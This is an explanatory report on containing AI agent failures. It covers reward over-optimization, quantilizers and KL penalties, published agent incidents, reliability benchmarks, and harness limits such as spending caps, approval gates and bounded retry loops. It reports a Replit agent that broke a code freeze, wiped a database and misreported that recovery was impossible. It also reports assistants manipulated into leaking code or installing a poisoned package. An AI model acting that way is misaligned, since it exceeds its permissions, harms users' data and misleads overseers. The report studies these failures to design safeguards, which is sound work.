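A model can also push one quantity too far without further training. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple numerical tasks. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step it saw the full history, with a separate score for each objective.

In one task, two models each had to keep a quantity near a target by choosing how much to add, while random changes moved it up or down. Both mostly succeeded. When they had to manage two independent quantities, they often did well for many steps and then drove one quantity far above its target.

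In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, then 20, 25 and 30. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. Under the task's scoring rules, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess. Unlike the language models that Gao and colleagues trained, GPT-4o mini was not exploiting an error in its reward, because the scores reflected the damage at every step.

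In another task, the model had to divide up to 10 units per step between two totals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 to the first total from step 11 onward. At the last step, those units earned about 0.9 points, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. The task's software enforced the limit of 10, which kept the total from growing faster and faster as it had in the earlier task.

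Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs as clear examples and did not report overall failure rates. Some runs went well throughout. One explanation they suggest is that the models copied their own earlier actions, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. The regular increases of five fit that explanation well. The models could reply only with numbers, so they could not use the written reasoning that greatly reduced self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' tests. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current reasoning model would fail in this way.

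### Choosing at random from a trusted set

If a system always takes the action with the highest score, a single badly overrated action can be enough to cause a disaster. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less extreme method called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which works in four steps:

1. The designer chooses a trusted set of actions and gives each a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
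2. The system ranks the actions by how useful it expects them to be.
3. It keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

At q = 1, the system simply imitates the trusted set. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the top-ranked action.

To find a limit on the expected harm, let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set and c(a) the harm it does, which is never below zero. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the system divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. No action's new probability, Q(a), can therefore exceed D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up all the actions gives:

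Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The sum on the right is the trusted set's expected harm. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times as high. The proof doesn't depend on the ranking, so the limit holds no matter how wrong the system's estimates are.

Suppose the trusted set contains 10,000 equally likely actions. One of them would cost $1 million, and the system mistakenly ranks it first:

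| Method | Chance of the disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Always taking the top action | Certain | $1,000,000 |

The limit applies only to the average. When the disaster happens, it still costs $1 million, so a quantilizer does not by itself turn a runaway failure into a bounded one.

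The proof also requires that the effects missing from the ranking do only harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if these effects can also do unlimited good. Suppose some drivers in a trusted set speed and others take great care, so the set looks safe on average. Ranking them by journey time would keep the speeders and discard the careful drivers.

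### Repeated choices and a poor trusted set

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If each choice does separate harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the expected total within 100 times what the trusted set would cause over the same number of choices. But some disasters require a combination of actions. Suppose one happens only after three particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the trusted set. People choosing independently would cause it once in a billion attempts. The quantilizer could take each of the three actions one time in ten and cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often.

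A designer can restore the factor of 100 by applying the quantilizer once, to whole plans, but the system then has to generate and compare complete plans before it acts. Or the designer can divide the factor of 100 among the individual choices. Over 1,000 choices, q would have to be about 0.995 each time, so the system could discard only the worst 0.5% of actions and would barely improve on imitation.

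The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted set is, and rare harms in that set are hard to measure. If 10,000 recorded actions include no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then cause a disaster in about 3% of its choices.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a designer who keeps lowering q may see performance improve until the system suddenly fails. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other agents as quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre by the standards of the trusted set. This is less reassuring if the people whose behavior makes up that set routinely delegate work to software.

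Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted set. In one task, a robot with one leg had to hop forward, but the proxy reward was how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximize that reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy reward in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car-driving and pinball tasks, even though pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. A low q also leaves little data to learn from. At q = 0.01, only about four of the 380 pinball recordings remain.

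### When a penalty for straying fails

Developers commonly train language models with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They hope the reward model's errors stay small near that starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this may not work if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

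For a simplified example, suppose the reward model sometimes gives a worthless answer an undeserved score of x. Training raises the chance of that answer to 10/x and leaves the rest of the model's behavior almost unchanged. The average reward then rises by about 10, while the answers get no better. The last two columns show the KL divergence this requires, depending on how rare the answer was in the reference model:

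| Undeserved score, x | Chance after training | KL if the original chance was 1/x² (heavy tail) | KL if the original chance was e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the more extreme the error, the smaller the penalty for exploiting it. In the second row, an answer that used to appear once in a million times now appears once in 100, which is 10,000 times as often, yet the KL divergence is only 0.08. It can stay that low because KL divergence is an average over all answers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would limit the increase for every answer to at most a hundredfold.

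Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. However, they think real errors are probably not independent of quality. Their negative result shows that harmful policies with a low penalty exist, but training may not find them.

They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for answers that the larger model scored undeservedly high found little to exploit. Producing the highest-scoring of them 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Future reward models could still have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

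A developer can prevent a model from raising its average score with a few extreme scores by capping the score of each answer. With a cap of 10, an answer that appears 1% of the time can add at most 0.1 to the average. Capping the average instead does not help, because a few extreme scores can still raise it to the cap. Ordinary over-optimization can still occur at scores below the per-answer cap.

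### What developers have tried

Of these protections, only KL penalties have a long record in widely used language models. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked so far. The evidence for cautious defaults comes from fairly small networks making single predictions, and the main remedies for goal misgeneralization come from simple games. Quantilizers have had even less practical testing. In a discussion in the newsletter of the AI research group Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

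Best-of-n sampling offers a similar guarantee without any training. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so its probability increases by at most a factor of n. With 100 samples, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the model sampled from, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Gao and colleagues' curves show that average quality can still decline while harm stays within that limit.

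A developer could lower the limit by having a model propose 100 complete plans and choosing one at random from the ten best. No plan would then be more than ten times as likely to be carried out as it would be if the model proposed only one. The agent would need 100 proposals for every plan it carried out, and it would be safe only if the model's ordinary plans very rarely did serious harm.

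## How severe have the failures of AI agents been?

Published accidents with AI agents mostly follow one of two patterns. Either a single action does all the damage, such as deleting a database, or the agent repeats an action that costs little each time until someone notices the total. Here are two examples of each:

| Accident | How long it lasted | Cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deleted a live database (July 2025) | One command | A rollback restored the data | Nothing left to stop |
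| An agent sent a mistaken cryptocurrency payment (February 2026) | One transfer | $250,000 | Nothing left to stop |
| An agent kept launching duplicate cloud servers (May 2026) | About 24 hours | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | The operator noticed the charges |
| An accounting agent repeated paid calls (published September 2026) | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Someone caught it |

The two patterns need different limits. A $500 spending cap would have stopped the accounting agent after about 150 calls, but it would not have protected the database. Asking a person to approve each action suits rare, drastic commands, but nobody could usefully review 15,000 calls in an hour.

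### One irreversible act

The software investor Jason Lemkin lost the database listed in the table while building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers write and run programs in a web browser. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

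The deletion therefore did much less harm than it first appeared. Whether an act can be undone often depends on whether a copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach. The agent's wrong answer could have done more damage, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data or rebuilt it by hand. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to keep customers' test databases separate from their live ones.

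Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit case and a purchase by Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. A Washington Post columnist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31 on a dozen without asking for confirmation. The mistake resembles the $250,000 payment in the table, but Operator had access to far less money.

agentrisk (2026), a list of 18 incidents hosted on the software site GitHub, describes an agent with access to a cryptocurrency wallet sending $250,000 instead of $4. The list is thin evidence for that payment. Cryptocurrency networks generally have no bank that can reverse a transfer, so if the entry is accurate, only the recipient could have returned the money.

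Leaks are also irreversible, and backups don't prevent them. In *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. The testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise, then gave it access to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive code to that account. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so a rule limiting which sites the assistant could contact did not prevent the leak.

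### Many cheap acts

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) is the original source for the accounting agent. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case for a company that runs its own agents. A global financial company had given an agent the job of resolving anomalies in its ledger. The failure unfolded in three steps:

1. The agent came to a corrupted entry with no valid value.
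2. The formatting tool it used on the entry failed.
3. The agent kept trying to correct the entry, and each attempt made more paid calls to other software.

The agent made more than 15,000 calls at an average of about $3.30 each, or at least $830 a minute. No attacker was involved. Churchill writes that someone caught the loop but doesn't say how. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and the episode disrupted live business transactions, whose cost is not included in the $50,000 spent on calls. An agent that repeats cheap actions can therefore also do lasting damage if some of those actions change records.

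*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a slower failure, the one involving the cloud servers. DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practice the routing techniques used on the internet. An operator asked an agent to scan it, a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The agent instead planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second using five large servers rented from AWS, with spare capacity in case of failure.

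According to Cross, most of the bill came from retries. When the agent ran into errors while setting up the servers, it resubmitted the same setup file, and each resubmission created another set of servers and load balancers. Duplicates like these are worse than repeated calls because a rented server keeps costing money until someone shuts it down.

Suppose an agent launches a new set of servers every hour, and each set costs $10 an hour. After 24 hours, the oldest set has run for 24 hours, the next for 23, and so on, for a total of 300 hours and $3,000. A single set would have cost $240. The agent repeated its mistake at a steady rate, but the total cost grew roughly with the square of the time. To reach a safe state, someone would have to stop the agent and also shut down everything it had started, because the servers would otherwise keep costing $240 an hour.

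DN42's members noticed the agent's traffic before its operator saw the bill. They tried to disrupt the agent with misdirection and streams of text meant to fill its memory, but it carried on. This is evidence that outsiders cannot rely on talking an agent into stopping. It is weaker evidence of resistance to shutdown, which is how Cross describes it, because the members had no authority over the agent and no way to switch it off, and Cross does not report any resistance when the operator shut it down.

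Both failures were runaway by the definition used here, because their cost depended on when somebody noticed. If the accounting agent had kept up its pace through an eight-hour night, it would have spent more than $400,000. The DN42 agent would have spent about $196,000 in a month at its average daily rate.

These sums are small compared with the $460 million that Knight Capital's trading software lost in 45 minutes, about 9,000 times what the accounting agent spent in a similar period. Agents' losses have been small partly because agents have been allowed to control so little, so these losses are a poor guide to what an agent with more access could do.

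### Accidents, attacks and counts

Reports about runaway agents often include thefts. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) opens with a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day. Attackers had stolen its access keys and used them to run AI models. No agent had malfunctioned, but a firm spending limit would have helped as much as it would with a runaway agent.

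Other attacks work through an agent. In an intrusion Mandiant investigated, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned, and the developer's computer installed it. The attacker then released a worm, a program that copies itself, which spread across about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole passwords and source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected a second employee's computer. The worm was ordinary malware that could spread without further mistakes from the assistant, so limiting the assistant's spending or number of steps would have come too late.

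*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, lists 137 incidents in which an AI agent damaged a real system, lost money or took unauthorized action in a user's name. About half involved deleted data or code. A chart also shows 30 service disruptions and 29 cases of hidden corruption, in which damage can keep accumulating because nobody knows about it. The counts are approximate, since the chart gives 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, while the text gives 65 and 19.

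Any such count depends on who chooses to publish. Lemkin was already posting about the Replit project, and the DN42 bill led to a public request for donations. The financial company in Mandiant's report remains anonymous. A company that restores a backup after a failure has little reason to tell anyone. Incident lists also favor dramatic cases. Agentrisk rates 14 of its 18 incidents as critical, which reflects how people choose incidents more than how agents usually fail.

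Selective reporting makes it especially hard to estimate an average loss. The mistaken cryptocurrency payment accounts for about four fifths of the dollar losses in the table at the start of this section, yet it has the weakest evidence. The three losses with a dollar figure average about $102,000, but without that payment, the other two average about $28,000.

Surveys of companies avoid some of this selection. Cross cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that most enterprises running AI agents had at least one related incident in the previous year. More than a third of the incidents caused direct financial loss. That figure does not show how severe the incidents were, because a $31 grocery order and a $50,000 cloud bill are both direct financial losses.

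### Measuring reliability in controlled tests

Researchers can record every run of a benchmark, including the uneventful ones. Rabanser and colleagues, whose safety score appeared in the first section, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All 15 are older than the models in the survival-game test described earlier.

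Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the first section, simulates an airline where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Only 26 of its original 50 tasks are verified, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser's team ran every task five times under ordinary conditions, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures.

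They divide reliability into four dimensions. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, gives each agent a score from 0 to 1 on each:

| Dimension | What it measures | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, with similar steps and costs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
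| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | 0.77–1.00 |

The main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, as does one that fails all five, but one that succeeds in four of five scores only 0.36. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the more accurate agents. A low consistency score therefore indicates that an agent's results are unpredictable,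 but doesn't measure how often it fails.

An earlier version of the consistency formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed. The dashboard and the final paper use the corrected formula, so their scores are not comparable with older published ones.

### Violations and their severity

The safety dimension combines two measures. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule:

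S_comp = (1/N) × Σ 1[vᵢ = ∅]

Here N is the number of tasks, vᵢ is the set of rules broken in task i, and the bracketed term equals 1 if that set is empty and 0 otherwise. Harm severity looks only at the tasks with violations:

S_harm = 1 − E[wᵢ | vᵢ ≠ ∅]

Here wᵢ is the weight of the worst violation in task i, on the first section's scale of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and E is the average. A higher S_harm therefore means milder violations. Suppose an agent breaks rules in four tasks out of 100, and the worst violations in those tasks are two low, one medium and one high. Its compliance is 0.96, and its average weight and harm score are both 0.5.

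The τ-bench rules cover unauthorized changes, correct payment amounts, identity checks and customers' attempts to get around company policy. A language model judges from the record of each run whether the agent broke any of them. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all models. Such errors matter more in an agent than in a chatbot because the agent issues the wrong refund itself.

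Rabanser and colleagues describe harm scores as generally high, meaning that most violations are low to moderate in severity. But the median harm score on the dashboard is 0.47, so a typical agent's violations average slightly worse than medium. Compliance ranges from 0.67 to 0.99, and high compliance doesn't guarantee that the remaining violations are mild. One agent has a compliance of 0.96 but a harm score of only 0.45.

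The best agents' harm scores are averages over very few violations. An agent with 98% compliance in 130 runs of τ-bench has only two or three violations. If one of three changes from low to high severity, the harm score falls by 0.25.

The scale also measures both kinds of accident poorly. A high-severity violation has a weight of 1 whether it costs $500 or $250,000, so the score doesn't distinguish a bad refund from a ruinous transfer. Since only the worst violation in a task counts, 15,000 low-severity violations in one run have the same weight as one. A judge might rate such a loop as severe overall, but the formula doesn't add up the repetitions.

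### Agents that cannot tell when they are wrong

An agent that recognized its mistakes could stop and ask for help before building on them. To test whether agents recognize their mistakes, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was in its result.

They distinguish calibration from discrimination. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the tasks it failed. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

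Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Discrimination scores on the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, so even the best agent puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

The most accurate agent, which completes 80.0% of its tasks, also has the highest compliance and the highest harm score. But its discrimination is only 0.54, so if a company had a person review the agent's least confident answers, the reviewer would find hardly more mistakes than by checking answers at random. The agent may still be the best choice because it makes the fewest mistakes, but the company would need another way to find them.

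Agents coped much better with open failures. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and every agent kept at least 81% of its normal accuracy. If each call fails independently, an agent that tries up to three times succeeds 99.2% of the time, so the test rewards retrying without penalizing the extra calls. The accounting agent's loop also began with a failed tool, but the corrupted ledger entry made every attempt fail, and retrying led to a $50,000 bill. A benchmark could check for this by including some tools that never recover and recording how much each agent spends before it gives up.

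On GAIA's harder tasks, Gemini and many Claude models took more actions, and their costs became less predictable. This hints at the problem, though taking more actions is sensible when the extra effort can solve the task.

### How often do the worst failures happen?

Neither incident reports nor benchmarks can show how severe agent failures have been. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which cover only a small part of what agents do, and tested each with a single harness, though another might have produced different failures. They acknowledge that the language model judging the violations can be wrong. They did not test deliberate attacks. An agent in a simulated airline also cannot bring down a real company's accounts, so the worst accidents cannot occur there.

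Even with a perfect simulation, testers would need far too many runs to confirm a very low failure rate, as with the aviation requirement described earlier. To confirm a disaster rate below one in 100,000 tasks, they would need about 300,000 runs, roughly 2,300 times the 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench, and a new model would probably be out before the tests finished.

Agents used by companies already carry out far more tasks than any benchmark includes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that these companies report and analyze incidents as safety-critical industries do. To calculate a failure rate, the companies would also have to publish how many tasks their agents attempted. Airlines can report accidents per million flights because safe flights are counted too. Without a count of agent tasks, Cyera's 137 incidents could represent one damaging failure in a thousand tasks or one in a billion.

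## Which fixed limits contain an AI agent's failures?

A fixed limit works even if nobody knows how often an agent fails or notices when it does. A harness that allows 200 tool calls blocks the 201st, whether the agent is doing good work or is stuck in a loop. The last limit in this table applies to child agents, which an agent launches to handle parts of its task.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
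|---|---|---|
| Step cap | The number of actions in a run | The harm one action can do |
| Spending cap | The charges that the software counts | Other charges, deleted data and leaks |
| Rate limit | Actions per minute or hour | The total over a long run, and any single harmful action |
| Restricted permissions | The systems and commands an agent can use | Harmful use of those systems and commands |
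| Prior approval | What an agent can do without a person's consent | Harmful actions that the person approves |
| Limit on child agents | How many helpers an agent can start | What each helper does |

If an agent takes at most N actions and each can cause at most h harm, the total harm is at most N × h. A step cap fixes N, and restricted permissions lower h. A rate limit fixes neither N nor h, and N keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

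A limit of ten calls a minute would still have helped with the accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, cutting its spending from $50,000 an hour to about $2,000. But the coding agent that wiped a live database needed only one command, so even a limit of one command a day would not have stopped it. Protecting the database would have required permissions that excluded deletion, a person who refused the command, or a copy of the data that the agent could not reach.

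The formula also fails if an action keeps costing money after the agent has stopped, as the rented servers in the DN42 case did. An operator can make h finite again by giving each server an expiry time. A server that costs $2 an hour and shuts itself down after 24 hours costs at most $48.

### Where to enforce the limit

An agent can ignore or lose a limit written in its instructions, so the harness has to enforce the limit. But a harness controls only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can run its own programs might find a password in a file and connect to a database directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The design assumes an attacker has taken full control of the agent, so it gives the agent no direct network route to the system it manages. A gateway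 checks every tool call, and then the system's own interface checks the resulting request. An agent that got around the gateway with stolen credentials would still face the second check.

Narasimha says the second check should cover both the agents' accounts and the tools' accounts, but the sample rule covers only the agents' accounts. Requests normally come from the tools' accounts, so if an operator copied the rule unchanged, those requests would not get the second check.

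### Permissions and approval

Narasimha sorts actions into four tiers and gives agents less freedom the closer they get to the live system. Staging is a copy of that system used for testing.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to apply it |
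| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

A permission that names only a command is often too broad. For example, changing how many copies of a program are running is routine, but setting the number to zero switches the program off. Narasimha's rules therefore check the number as well as the command. Such rules can't ensure that a permitted action is wise, so an agent may still restart a healthy program for a bad reason.

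When an action needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows a reviewer the exact command, a preview of its effects, the agent's reasons and who asked for it. The approval expires after a while and covers only that command, so an agent cannot use permission for one change to make another.

Requiring human approval limits harm only as well as the reviewer spots harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day and one request in 3,000 is harmful. At 20 seconds each, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day on them and sees a harmful one about every ten days. Reviewers in that position tend to start approving everything, which is known as approval fatigue. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful requests, harmful actions become half as common but no less severe. Forbidding the worst actions outright gives a firmer limit and leaves the reviewer with fewer requests. Narasimha offers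 no measurements of how well any of this works.

Reviewing a plan takes less time than reviewing every action in it. Carbowitz and Kumar (2026), in *SPOQ*, tested plan review on software projects, using a method developed at their own company. When a person reviewed the plan before the agents started work, the defects left at the end fell from 0.47 to 0.03 per task. But an agent can depart from an approved plan unless the harness compares its actions with the plan.

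### Caps, alerts and balances that refill

Companies that sell access to AI models offer several spending controls that sound alike. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that an alert sends a notification but lets requests continue. A hard limit makes further requests fail for the rest of the month, unless someone raises or removes it. To get a hard limit, customers have to switch on enforcement as well as enter a monthly amount.

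OpenAI warns that even a hard limit takes effect after a short delay, so spending can slightly exceed it. The overshoot depends on how fast the agent spends. If the delay were two minutes, an agent spending $830 a minute, as the accounting agent did, would go $1,660 over. The limit also resets every month, so a $1,000 limit allows $12,000 a year. It covers only OpenAI's charges, so it would not count an agent's paid calls to other companies' software.

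Requests fail when a prepaid balance runs out, but automatic reloading can keep an AI agent spending. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, reloading is on by default when a customer sets up an account, and it buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a chosen threshold. Unless the customer sets the optional monthly limit on these purchases, a looping agent can keep spending until a payment fails or somebody notices, which makes the failure runaway. OpenAI also tells customers not to rely on the balance as an "instantaneous spending cutoff", because late charges can push it below zero.

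OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists rate limits separately because they control only how quickly a customer uses the service. It adds that retrying after a spending error will not restore access. A harness should therefore treat a spending error as final instead of retrying, as it normally would after a brief fault.

A provider can also change what a limit does. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer pointed to an earlier report that the monthly limit for whole organizations had become only a notification. In *Pricing page*, another customer complained that OpenAI still promised on its website to stop serving requests once a customer reached the budget, but offered only an email alert. Both complaints predate the current hard limits.

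### A ceiling calculated before the run

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, September 2026) describes a harness that lets an operator calculate the worst case before an agent starts. The harness divides a job into stages. In each stage, the agent makes an attempt, and a separate program that the agent cannot edit accepts or rejects the result. The stage ends when an attempt passes or the agent runs out of attempts. If a later stage fails, the harness can perform what the paper calls a repair, sending the job back to an earlier stage and giving the agent fresh attempts from there on.

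If stage i allows mᵢ attempts and the whole job allows R repairs, the total number of attempts A has a ceiling:

A ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵢ

A job whose three stages allow 5, 10 and 5 attempts, with two repairs, can therefore use at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. To limit total spending, the operator also needs to cap the cost of each attempt. With a cap of $2 per attempt, the job can cost at most $120. The harness has an optional cap on tokens, but the paper's proofs cover only attempts and elapsed time.

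Bhardwaj and colleagues insist on one repair allowance for the whole job. If each stage had its own allowance, and every repair refilled it along with the stage's attempts, two stages could send the job back and forth forever without either exceeding its limit. Separate allowances would also end this loop eventually, provided nothing refilled them.

To check the arithmetic, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the harness a simple program that fixed one faulty record per attempt, with a cap of ten attempts. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine tests. The jobs with 12 and 16 faulty records stopped unfinished after ten attempts.

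The paper also proves that the harness never marks a job as done on the agent's word alone, because every stage needs a recorded pass from the checking program. That program can still be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their checks on 60 samples that kept their structure but had lost their content, such as a contract with headings and no text under them, and the checks accepted 14. The proofs also don't limit what an agent does within an attempt, which can include many tool calls, so an agent could delete a database on its first attempt and stay within the ceiling.

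The harness also limits time, and part of that limit can be reserved for handover notes. If one minute of a ten-minute limit is reserved, the agent works for nine minutes and then has one minute to record what it has done. The checking program may run past the limit, because stopping it early would leave no verdict. In the released software, the check can take as long as the limit, so a run with a ten-minute limit can last up to 20 minutes.

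### A limit that nothing enforced

After finishing their proofs, Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered that their software did not properly enforce time limits. Each of the 69 jobs in their catalog had a declared time limit, which the software displayed before each run and recorded afterward. But the software checked the elapsed time against the limit only between attempts. One job with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt before an unrelated default setting stopped it.

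The missing enforcement had hidden a second mistake, which was that most jobs allowed only 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts. The demonstration program used in testing needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt, so tests never reached the limit. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per attempt and a maximum of 270.6 seconds, so 60 seconds was enough for about one attempt. Bhardwaj and colleagues now allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus the reserve.

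They recommend asking about every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test fails, the limit is only a label. When they deleted the repaired time check, a job with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and the test failed. They also deleted the code that uses a saved record to count repairs. The job then never ended, because the count went back to zero whenever the program restarted.

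An operator can test a spending cap in much the same way. The operator sets a $1 cap on a test account and runs a script that tries to spend $2, which the cap should block. The operator then removes the cap and runs the script again. If the script still fails, something other than the cap was blocking it. Repeating the test periodically would also show whether the provider had turned the cap into an alert.

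### A budget that weakened feedback

When several agents react to one another, a cap on each can reduce the feedback between them as well as limit each one's losses. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested one such cap, a budget, in May using the Beer Game, a classic business simulation. Four AI agents ran a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every agent decided how much to order from the next company up the chain. Deliveries typically took two weeks, and only the retailer saw customer demand. Each company paid for holding stock and for failing to fill orders.

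The game is hard because an agent that runs out of beer may panic and order far too much, and its supplier then sees a surge in demand and orders even more. If customers want 4 more cases a week and every company orders twice the increase it sees, the retailer orders 8 extra cases, the wholesaler 16, the distributor 32 and the factory 64. If a limit stops any company from ordering more than 10 extra cases, the increases are 8, 10, 10 and 10, so they stop growing after the wholesaler.

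Long and colleagues used a fixed budget for the whole game instead of a weekly limit. Each agent could spend at most twice the total customer demand, and the software rejected any order that exceeded the agent's remaining budget. Customers in the standard game order 184 cases over 25 weeks, so an agent could order at most 368 if one unit of budget buys one case. Average costs for the whole chain fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, which had the lowest costs even without a budget, the paper gives a reduction of 3% in one place and 22% in another.

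The budget restricted purchases, but the measured costs came from stock and unfilled orders. The savings therefore reflect steadier ordering, though the experiment doesn't separate what each agent saved on its own stock from what it saved by not causing its supplier to overreact. The budget also made results more consistent. With Qwen-3 4B, it reduced the cost of the worst of 30 runs by 45%. Using the most common of 100 answers to each question did not make the model's orders steadier.

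Long and colleagues could set a sensible budget because they knew the total demand in advance. A real company has to estimate it. A budget that is too loose gives little protection against panic, and one that is too tight leaves the company out of stock when demand really rises. Training Qwen-3 4B on the costs of the whole chain reduced average costs by 40%, more than the budget did. But this training requires cost data from every company in the chain, and separate companies may not want to share it.

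### Undoing an action

An operator can also reduce the harm an action does by making it reversible. Four common methods work at different points:

- **Dry run.** The software shows what a command would change without changing anything. The preview can be out of date by the time the command runs.
- **Delayed deletion.** The software hides a deleted file at once but erases it only after, say, 30 days.
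- **Backup.** A copy made every hour limits the loss to an hour's work, if the agent can't delete the copies.
- **Checkpoint.** The harness saves the state of a task at each step so that the agent can go back to an earlier one.

All four depend on a person or the agent noticing the mistake in time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days but takes 45 to discover that records were corrupted, every remaining backup may contain the corruption.

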